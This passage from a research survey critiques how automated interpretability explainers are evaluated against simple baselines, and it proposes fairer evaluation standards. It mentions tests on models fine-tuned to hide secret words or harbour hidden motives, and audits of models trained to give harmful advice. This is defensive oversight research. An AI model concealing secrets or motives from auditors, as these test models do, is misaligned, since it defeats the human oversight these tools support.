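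A high lookup score is not a defect in itself, because people do repeat questions, and Lewis and colleagues point out that a small lookup system could be useful where memory is scarce. Overlap between training and test questions matters when researchers use the overall score as evidence that a model can answer new questions. Splitting the test by overlap separates recall of familiar questions from the ability to answer new ones, without any retraining. Grouping SAE features by similarity to their nearest training feature would allow the same separation for explainers.

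## How much of the reported skill the baselines account for

On many published tests, a simple baseline achieves more than half of an explainer's score above the floor, and on some it achieves all of it. On fewer tests it achieves very little, mostly when the answer is in neither the input text nor any stored data. The share varies too much between tests for a single figure to describe the field.

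### The comparisons side by side

Each row of the table compares a method with a simple baseline on the same test. "Assumed 0" means nobody measured what guessing or a shuffled explanation would score.

| Method and test | Simple baseline | Method's score | Baseline's score | Floor | Baseline share | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's neuron descriptions, simulator score | Order of the excerpts | 0.160 | 0.227 | 0 | 1.42 | The score rewards knowing which excerpts are active |
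| Trained labeller, held-out features, simulator score | Copying the nearest label | 45.1 | 33.7 | Assumed 0 | 0.75 | Training adds something to copying |
| Trained labeller, full activations | Copying the nearest label | 49.7 | 38.9 | Assumed 0 | 0.78 | One copied label goes a long way |
| Trained labeller, activation differences | Copying the nearest label | 32.0 | 18.5 | Assumed 0 | 0.58 | Searching one layer raises the share to 0.89 |
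| LatentQA on Llama, six kinds of fact | Reader of the input text | 0.64 | 0.64 | Assumed 0 | 1.0 | The questions do not require activations |
| LatentQA on Ministral, six kinds of fact | Reader of the input text | 0.61 | 0.68 | Assumed 0 | 1.1 | The same |
| Activation oracle, reasons for backtracking | Reader of the words at the turn | 66% | 47% | 25% | 0.54 | Little, with only 15 questions |
| Natural language autoencoder, reconstruction | Summaries of the text | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.54 | Text summaries explain much of the activation |
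| Natural language autoencoder, hidden motive | Agents without it | 12–15% | Under 3% | Assumed 0 | Under 0.25 | The explanations help an auditor |
| Natural language autoencoder, true account among rivals | Reader of the transcript | 12.0% | 99.7% | Already subtracted | 8.3 | The explanations lack most details |
| GPT-4o predicting its own answers | Llama trained on those answers | 49.4% | 36.6% | 32.6% | 0.24 | The target has a clear advantage |
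| Llama predicting whether it gives in to "Are you sure?" | GPT-4o trained on its behaviour | 74.5% | 76.5% | 50% | 1.08 | The target has no advantage |
| Sparse autoencoder, accuracy of labels | Directions kept near random values | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.93 | The score barely depends on the directions |
| NeuMF, film recommendations | Tuned matrix factorization | 70.9% | 72.9% | 9.9% | 1.03 | The neural network was unnecessary |
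| ELECTRA, ranking news articles | Tuned keyword search | 0.548 | 0.451 | Assumed 0 | 0.82 | A large advance despite the high share |
| BART, factual questions | Copying the nearest answer | 26.5% | 26.7% | Assumed 0 | 1.01 | BART mostly recalled old answers |

The baseline matches or beats the method in seven of the 16 rows, gets more than half of the method's score in another seven, and gets less than a quarter of it in the other two. These rows are a selection, so the counts don't show how often baselines do this well in general.

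In seven of the eight areas, some simple baseline roughly tied with or beat a more elaborate method. The exception is feature labelling, where copying never matched an explainer built from the target model. But each area also has a test on which the simple baselines clearly lost. For example, token tables did worse than graphs that include context, and keyword search did worse than BERT. Whether a baseline wins therefore depends at least as much on the test as on the method.

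Pepper and colleagues looked for the unstated name in questions like the one about the author of *The Republic*. Their adapter found it in 73.0% of cases at its best layer, and a linear probe found it in 67.0%, which is 0.92 of the adapter's score. The adapter could still be useful because it writes free text, while a probe can only choose from a fixed list of names.

### Why the shares cannot be averaged

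An average across these results would mix correlations, percentages of correct answers, and a fraction of variance, which have little in common. Half of the floors are assumed rather than measured. The baselines also had very different amounts of information. The transcript reader was given a whole conversation, while the autoencoder it was compared with described a single activation. The baseline compared with the oracle was given little more than the word "Wait".

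Averaging ratios can also mislead. Suppose a method scores eight times as high as the baseline on one test, and the baseline scores eight times as high as the method on another. With a floor of 0, the shares are 0.125 and 8, and their average is about 4. This makes the baseline look four times as good as the method, although each outscored the other by the same factor.

Even for one method and one baseline, the share depends on the amount of training data. Li and colleagues give enough detail to recalculate the simulator-score shares for an explainer trained on only 0.8% of the labels. The shares fall from 0.75 to 0.52 for held-out features, from 0.78 to 0.48 for full activations, and from 0.58 to 0.54 for activation differences.

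The choice of metric can matter even more. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares its new method's labels with the stored Neuronpedia labels on Qwen3-4B. The stored labels had an average generation score of 0.17 over four layers, against 0.40 for the new labels. On a test of predicting activations, the stored labels scored 0.66 and the new ones 0.68. With a floor of 0, the baseline share is 0.43 on the first test and 0.97 on the second.

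Finally, equal shares can mean very different things in practice. Keyword search has a share of 0.82 against ELECTRA, and the remaining gap is a large advance. A similar gap for copied labels may only mean that a judge prefers one wording to another.

### Which baselines recent papers report

Ten papers from late 2025 and 2026 give a first impression of how often researchers run trivial baselines. Each paper proposes or tests a way to describe a language model's features or activations in words. The papers are a convenience sample, found by following leads on this topic rather than by a systematic search.

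Three of the ten are new here. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains adapters that let one verbalizer read the activations of several models. The other two use agents to improve feature labels. *SAGE* starts with four possible explanations of a feature, writes sentences to test them, and revises the explanations based on whether the feature was active. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) revises a label up to four times and can also search for features related to a topic.

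In the table, "no" covers only the main experiments, and an appendix may contain more. A dash means the check does not apply, because the explainer is an outside model that already works from text. "Outputs only" means the baseline could query the target model but not access its activations.

| Paper | Nearest neighbour or lookup | Text-only | Null control | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | One task | No | Yes |
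| Han and colleagues | No | – | No | – |
| Karvonen and colleagues, on activation oracles | No | Outputs only | No | No |
| Pepper and colleagues | No | One task | Examples without scores | No |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | No | Outputs only | Some tests | No |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | Case study | Case study | Yes |
| Blasi Núñez and colleagues | No | Outputs only | Yes | No |
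| Torrielli and colleagues | No | Only for choosing tokens | Yes | No |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | No | – | Only for finding features | – |

Only one of the ten papers has a nearest-neighbour or lookup baseline. The text-only check applies to eight papers, and none of them runs it on all of its main tests. Null controls are more common. Three papers use them for central results, and four use them in a more limited way. Three of eight papers compare the target model with another model as explainer.

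*Universal Activation Verbalizer* includes three informative null controls: a random adapter, an adapter trained on mismatched pairs of activations and answers, and the trained verbalizer with the activations removed. Without activations, the trained verbalizer still improved substantially on classification questions but stayed weak on specific facts and summaries. It had evidently learned from training what typical answers look like, which is enough to raise scores on some tests.

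Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked how often the explanations for one model named a word that a different model was hiding. They found that "book", and to a lesser extent "song", came up for nearly every model. The success rates for these two words are therefore high partly because the verbalizer tends to produce them whatever word the model is hiding.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando rank each feature's original label and up to four revisions on seven metrics, but they don't control for the revisions outnumbering the original. If all five labels were equally good, a revised label would come first 80% of the time. They report that a revised label came first for 79.2% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.3% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet, and only 63.5% with GPT-4o mini. The Claude 4 Sonnet figure is within the margin of error of 80%.

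These win rates are therefore not evidence that revision improves the typical label. The expected rate would be somewhat lower if the agent often stopped early. Some individual revisions also look like real improvements. In one, the original label described expressions of knowledge about technology and missed that the feature responds to informal French. Giving the original label four rewordings would make the comparison fair, much like the control Pepper and colleagues used for their six candidate labels.

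*SAGE* would benefit from comparison with a lookup table. Han and colleagues present four features to show that their labels are more precise than the stored ones. Three respond to particular strings: the end of "can't", the word "terrestrial", and the Java error name "IllegalArgument". A table of single tokens and token pairs could probably predict when all three activate. The new labels are still an improvement, but it is unclear whether finding them requires an agent built on GPT-5.

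These ten papers don't establish a rate for the field. Even if they were a random sample, one "yes" in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. They also aren't independent, since several share authors and all ten come from about six groups.

The case studies have their own selection problem. Researchers often re-examine a method because they already suspect a weakness, and a check that finds nothing wrong is harder to publish. Both raise the observed share of baseline wins. Researchers who propose a method have the opposite incentive, to report the baselines it beats, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

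### When baselines win

Most of the results follow from whether the baseline can find the answer in the input text or a near-copy of it in stored data.

The six kinds of fact are the standard example of answers in the text. Zhao and colleagues provide a cleaner example, because they measured both the floor and a text reader's score. They ran their target model on 250 harmful requests and tested whether each request's intent could be recovered from one activation. A model that guessed without any text scored 0.07 (the floor), their best inverter scored 0.77, and a model that read the original request scored 0.99. The text reader's baseline share is therefore 1.31. For the category of harm, where the floor was 0.26, the share is 1.13.

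Near-copies in the training data explain why BART could not beat a lookup on factual questions, and probably why copied feature labels score higher as the training set grows. A copied label can also match when the directions are not particularly close, because different features sometimes have identical labels. In a public SAE from the company Goodfire, 51 features share the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet". If this label were copied from one of these features to another, a judge comparing it with the stored label would give it full marks. But when Pepper and colleagues wrote texts from this label for one of the features, only 2% of the texts activated the feature, compared with 98% to 100% of texts written from their adapter's labels.

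When the answer is in neither place, simple baselines usually do badly. In the secret-word test, the activation oracle of Karvonen and colleagues was right 21% of the time, and the best earlier tool with access to the model's internals was right 4% of the time, a share of 0.19. Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared several methods on three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give harmful advice. An agent that could ask the models up to five questions averaged 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 5. Using activations from neutral prompts, the natural language autoencoder scored 2.67, an activation oracle 3.18 and the activation difference lens 3.55. If scores are measured from the scale's minimum of 1, the questioning agent's share is 0.48 against the autoencoder and 0.31 against the lens.

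A model's behaviour can reveal information that is missing from the text. In the secret-keeping tests, the strongest method without access to the model's internals was to have the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is". This method beat the activation oracle on one of the three tasks.

Karvonen and colleagues state that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone, but in one task the prompt contains the secret instruction in base64, a standard encoding that many language models can decode. The oracle scored 59% on that task, and the best earlier tool with access to internals scored 52%. It would be more important to compare the oracle with a baseline that reads only the text and can decode base64.

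An outside model does well as a baseline if it gets a good translation of the target's activations. On full activations, the outside Qwen explainer of Li and colleagues had a share of only 0.42, with a translation fitted to SAE directions. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* fits the translation to real activations from several hundred thousand texts. With that translation, a Qwen model half the size of the Llama target scored 0.274 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, while Llama's own verbalizer scored 0.286. That is a share of 0.96, though the floor is unknown and the questions were about the input text. The result supports the view that much of the target's advantage in labelling comes from reading activations in its own vector space.

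### Causes shared with recommender systems and search

Weak baselines have become standard in interpretability, as they did in recommender research. Most new verbalizers are compared with Patchscopes or SelfIE, which need no training and perform very badly. Almost any trained method will beat them by a wide margin, so doing so is little evidence of which kind of training is needed. Stored Neuronpedia labels are a similarly weak baseline for new labelling methods.

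Researchers in all three fields have also put much more effort into their own methods than into the baselines. In recommender systems and search, other researchers later tuned the baselines and reran the comparisons, but this has hardly begun in interpretability. Tuning the neighbourhood size and shrink term made ItemKNN competitive, but Li and colleagues copied the label of a single neighbour without any such tuning. The table's shares for copied labels could therefore be too low.

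Automated interpretability differs most from recommendation and search in its ground truth. A recommender succeeds if it lists a film that the user went on to watch, and a search engine is scored against the judgments of people who read the documents. Both standards have flaws, but neither comes from the methods under test. Feature labels have no such standard, because language models write the reference labels, predict activations from them, and judge whether two labels agree.

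So it is harder to tell what a baseline's win means in interpretability than in the other two fields. ItemKNN beats a neural network by finding more of the held-out films, but copied labels that beat a trained explainer may be more accurate or may just resemble the reference labels, which came from the same pipeline. The same doubt applies when the explainer wins. Retuning the baselines would settle most disputes about recommenders, but it can't show whether labels scored well because they were accurate or because they resembled the reference labels.

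Some interpretability tests do have an independent standard. Researchers know which secret word they trained a model to hide, and they can remove a hint and see whether the answer changes. These tests produced the clearest successes and failures, including the autoencoder's success at naming secret words and its failure to report that a hint had changed an answer. But models with planted secrets are unusual, and a tool that works on them may not work on ordinary models.

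Criticism has spread faster in automated interpretability than in search, where the 2009 warning had little effect for a decade. Millicent Li and colleagues published their text-only comparison in September 2025. A year later, Torrielli and colleagues designed a test to rule out text inversion, which they called the usual objection to such methods.

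## Proposed standards for evaluating explainers

Researchers who publish an explainer should compare it with the simplest method that could produce the same results. The right baseline depends on what they claim. For example, copying the nearest label can test whether training helped, but not whether the explainer has privileged access. The standards proposed here therefore match baselines to claims, then set rules for a fair comparison.

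### Existing guidelines

Korznikov and colleagues offer the most ready-to-use procedure, a four-step protocol for new types of SAE. Researchers train the three frozen baselines with the same data and settings as the new SAE. They then evaluate all four on every measure that supports their claim, and repeat the training with several random seeds if they can. Finally, they interpret the gap on each measure separately rather than giving an overall pass or fail. Heap and colleagues randomise the target model instead of the SAE and want such baselines to become routine. They also ask for measures of how abstract a feature is, because the usual scores can be high for features that respond to a single token.

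*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends null controls to interpretability in general. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis seemed to show brain regions responding, because it did not correct for the number of tests. The paper lists controls that need no retraining, such as shuffling labels, reinitialising one block of layers, or rotating all activations at random. A rotation preserves the distances between activations but mixes the neurons together, so it can test whether single neurons are better units than arbitrary directions. If a result beats all of B random controls, its p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 controls are enough to get below 0.05.

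Bauer and colleagues recommend AObench as a starting point for evaluating verbalizers. They also note that researchers can directly check whether a task is hard for a reader of the text. Denamganaï adds a baseline floor measured with evidence from the wrong conversation.

Barez and colleagues propose a broader five-step protocol. Researchers define the behaviour and what counts as success, choose baselines, and apply the method with varied seeds and settings. They then evaluate it on five dimensions, including stability and causal validity, and report the results for all five along with the failures. The suggested baselines include random directions, single neurons, probes and principal components (the directions in which activations vary most). *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, on falsifiability, reproducibility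 and predictability, and finds that none meets all three standards.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes that guidelines should develop from a public platform for critiques, replications and negative results. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism, and a third that later showed both were partly right. It also warns that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, a risk that applies to the standards below too.

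Most of these proposals compare a method with a random or weakened version of itself. Such controls are necessary, but comparing the method with a strong, simple competitor is a harder test. Comparisons with tuned competitors of this kind overturned most of the claimed advances in recommender systems.

### A baseline for each claim

| Claim | Comparison it needs | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Training taught the explainer to label features | Tuned retrieval of stored labels, and a token lookup table | Copying one label reached about three quarters of a trained explainer's score |
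| The explainer reads a model's internals | A reader of the input text, and answers from reconstructed text | A text reader tied with LatentQA on six kinds of fact |
| A model has self-knowledge | A capable outside model trained on the same examples | GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would give in to "Are you sure?" as well as Llama did |
| A new score measures the quality of explanations | Shuffled explanations and an untrained network | SAEs on untrained networks scored about as well as SAEs on trained ones |
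| The explainer helps an auditor | The same auditor without it | Three tools did not improve predictions made from the conversation alone |

The text reader should be a copy of the verbalizer's base model. It should receive the same question-answering training and have access to all the text that the activations could reflect. For claims of self-knowledge, the outside model should be as similar to the target as possible. If the outside model reads activations, it needs a translation fitted to real activations.

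Some test questions should have answers that are not in the text. Millicent Li and colleagues suggest using facts that only the target has learned, through fine-tuning or a later training cut-off, and questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently. If the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, it may be reading them. Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, which makes a good null control. The verbalizer had learned facts about invented people that the target had never seen, so a verbalizer that faithfully read the target's activations should have scored zero. LatentQA still named the right attribute 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute.

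If the verbalizer fails on such questions, researchers should use a probe to check whether the activation contains the answer. The arithmetic and hint tests for natural language autoencoders included this check.

A new score should also penalise labels that are only partly wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* proposes two tests. One removes half of the inputs that a correct label covers, and the other adds as many wrong inputs as there are right ones. Of 18 metrics, only five, including F1 and ordinary correlation, reliably dropped in both tests. However, correlation failed the second test when half of the texts came from a neuron's strongest activations, as in OpenAI's top-and-random scores.

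Balanced accuracy, a common score for detection and fuzzing, also failed the second test, because many features are rare. Suppose a feature is active on 1 text in 1,000, and a label covers all of these texts plus an equal number of others. The label is wrong about only 0.1% of the inactive texts, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, compared with an F1 of 0.67; a perfect label would score 1 on both.

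### Rules for a fair comparison

Baselines should get the same tuning budget as the explainer, on the same validation data. If researchers try 50 settings for the explainer, they should also try 50 for the retrieval baseline, varying the similarity measure, the number of neighbours and the method for combining their labels. Untuned baselines were the most common flaw in the recommender studies.

Baselines should also get as many attempts as the explainer, since having six candidate labels to choose from explained about half of one adapter's lead over the stored labels. They should be allowed to skip as many cases too, because skipping can raise accuracy. On a secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 94.3% when they kept only the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed.

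Researchers should remove near-duplicates between training and test data, or at least score them separately. BART's results on factual questions show how much a model can gain from these near-duplicates.

Significance tests should be paired, meaning that they compare two methods on the same items. Millicent Li and colleagues use *McNemar's test*, which considers only the items that exactly one method got right. Take 1,000 invented questions on which the verbalizer alone is right 60 times and the text reader alone is right 40 times:

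(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4, which gives p ≈ 0.046

The same 2-point lead would not be significant in an unpaired test if both methods were right about half the time. Researchers who run six such tests should lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, as Millicent Li and colleagues do with a Bonferroni correction. This lead would not be significant at that threshold either. When several test items come from one conversation, the conversation should be the unit of analysis, as in Denamganaï's tests.

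The floor should be measured separately for each method. In Denamganaï's test with paraphrased accounts, one automatic reader of the explanations scored 0.721, the highest of any method that did not see the transcript. It still scored 0.699 with explanations from the wrong conversations, so the explanations contributed almost nothing. Floors can also differ between answers. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found the word "book" in 40% of the explanations for Qwen models that were hiding a different word. If "book" appeared in 60% of the explanations for the model that was hiding it, only the extra 20 percentage points would be evidence of success.

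Researchers should check language-model judges for order bias by presenting each pair of accounts in both orders. When Denamganaï showed a judge two true accounts of the same conversation, the judge gave the one shown first an average probability of 0.69. It picked the same account in both orders only 28% of the time.

They should also repeat the scoring with different example passages and texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a stability check based on the intraclass correlation:

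ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance between repeats)

A score passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and the highest-scoring features from two runs overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict. None of the four scores in the study reached an ICC of 0.5 across random draws of passages, and the highest was 0.35, for fuzzing on Pythia. Until scores improve, researchers should not use a single draw to claim that one feature is more interpretable than another. Comparisons of averages are less demanding, but they need a margin based on how much the averages vary between runs.

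Papers should report the floor and the baseline share next to each main result. They should also state the text source, how passages were chosen, the number of draws and the labelling model, as the checklist in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* requires. Their code should include the baselines, which recommender papers often left out. Publishing every method's outputs would let others compare methods item by item and rescore the outputs with a better judge.

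### An evaluation plan for a trained labeller

Suppose researchers train an explainer on a million labelled SAE features (an invented number) and claim that it can label directions unlike those it was trained on.

They choose the test features first, then delete every training feature with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to any of them. If each of 2,100 test features had 30 near-duplicates in other layers, this would remove 63,000 training features, or about 6%. They then divide the test features into two groups by each feature's similarity to its closest remaining training feature. The near group has similarities of 0.4 to 0.7, and the far group has similarities below 0.4. They treat the validation features the same way.

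Each method produces one label per feature. Comparing this new label with the stored one would reward copying the stored label's mistakes, so the main score is an F1 on fresh text. For precision, a language model picks 20 passages that fit the new label, and the researchers count how many activate the feature. For recall, the researchers take 20 passages that activate the feature, and the language model judges how many fit the new label.

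The number of features needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² · s² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between two methods' scores on the same feature, which the researchers estimate from validation features. The constants set a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a difference of size d. With d = 3 points and s = 30, n is about 1,050, so the plan has 2,100 test features. If each method's scores also had a standard deviation of 30, testing the methods on separate features would require 2,100 features per method in each group.

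The researchers compare the explainer with a single copied label, tuned retrieval and a small adapter like the one Pepper and colleagues used. They also run two null controls, one with shuffled labels and one with an explainer trained on the same vector for every feature, and use the higher of the two control scores as the floor. They score all features on one draw of passages and 200 of the features on four more draws.

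| Method | Near group, F1 | Baseline share | Far group, F1 | Baseline share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 8 | – | 8 | – |
| Same vector for every feature (floor) | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Nearest label, copied | 34 | 0.61 | 20 | 0.29 |
| Tuned retrieval | 44 | 0.89 | 24 | 0.43 |
| Small adapter | 43 | 0.86 | 36 | 0.86 |
| Trained explainer | 48 | – | 40 | – |
| Stored labels | 46 | – | 45 | – |

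With s = 30, each difference has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.8 points. The explainer beats tuned retrieval by 4 points in the near group and 16 in the far group, so the claim holds. Its lead in the near group would have been 14 points against a single copied label. The small adapter gets most of the same gain in both groups, so the researchers could not attribute that gain to fine-tuning a whole model.

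Other results would permit different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Explainer beats tuned retrieval in the near group only | It uses related labels better than retrieval does, but may not be able to label unfamiliar directions |
| Explainer ties with tuned retrieval in both groups | This test gives no reason to train an explainer, though its labels may be right |
| Explainer ties with the small adapter | Fine-tuning the whole model made no measurable difference |
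| Explainer beats the stored labels | It improves on its training data |
| Every method scores close to the floor | The test cannot show which labels are good |

Two methods should be called tied only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within 3 points of zero. A nonsignificant difference is not enough. With an interval of ±1.8, the measured difference has to be under 1.2 points. Otherwise the comparison is inconclusive.

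### Objections

The scoring in this plan requires a language model to pick or judge about 812,000 passages. At 300 tokens per passage and an assumed price of $0.50 per million tokens, that costs about $120, compared with about $1,500 to label even the small training set of 1,024 features per layer. Baselines that need training take more compute. Korznikov and colleagues report about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE, so adding three frozen baselines raises the total from 12 hours to 48, and using three seeds raises it to 144. For very large SAEs, researchers could reasonably run the frozen baselines on one layer or a smaller dictionary and limit their claims accordingly.

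A new method may lose to a tuned baseline at first and still be worth developing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, and Lan and colleagues want guidelines to set only minimal requirements. The standards here apply to claims, so researchers could still publish a method that loses if they do not present it as an advance over the baseline. Strong baselines did not hold back BERT, which beat tuned keyword search soon after its release. But reviewers might reject honest papers with unimpressive results, as Armstrong and colleagues feared in search, and a reporting standard alone cannot prevent that.

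**Label efficiency and readability.** An explainer that ties with a baseline may still need fewer labels or produce text that people can use more easily. Either is a good reason to prefer it, but each is a separate claim that researchers should test. For label efficiency, they can report the score at several training-set sizes, as Li and colleagues did for feature labels. For readability, they can compare how well people perform a task with the explanations, with the baseline's output, and with fluent explanations of the wrong feature. The last condition matters because people may find an explanation helpful even when it is wrong.

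A critic who tries many baselines and reports the best one will sometimes beat a good method by luck. If ten baselines were exactly as good as the method, and each score had an independent random error of 0.9 points, the best of the ten would score about 1.4 points too high on average. Researchers should therefore choose the main baseline on validation data, before seeing the test results. They should also state what information each method had. Comparing a reader of the full transcript with a verbalizer given a single activation is a fair way to decide which an auditor should use, but not to measure how well the verbalizer reads its activation.

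### Remedies from recommender systems and search

Recommender and search researchers have good evidence that three practices expose weak comparisons: tuning old methods and rerunning them, adding new rankers to tuned keyword search, and splitting test questions by their overlap with the training data.

All three carry over to interpretability. The equivalent of adding a ranker to keyword search is to give someone the transcript and the explanation together:

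additive gain = score with transcript and explanation − score with transcript alone

This is the most relevant measure for an auditor who already has the transcript.

The evidence for remedies that prevent weak comparisons is poorer. Neither shared code nor shared test collections stopped researchers from using weak baselines. The Netflix Prize got people to improve old methods, but it is a single case and offered a large cash prize. Reviewing papers before their results are known is still only a proposal in search, but psychology adopted it after its replication crisis, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

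A public leaderboard for feature labels would probably work less well than one for film ratings, because a language model would supply the scores and contestants could win by learning which labels that model scores highly. A contest would be safer if it tested explainers on facts the organisers control, such as secrets they have trained into a model. They would need new secrets for every round, as TREC uses new queries, so that nobody could tune a verbalizer to the old ones.
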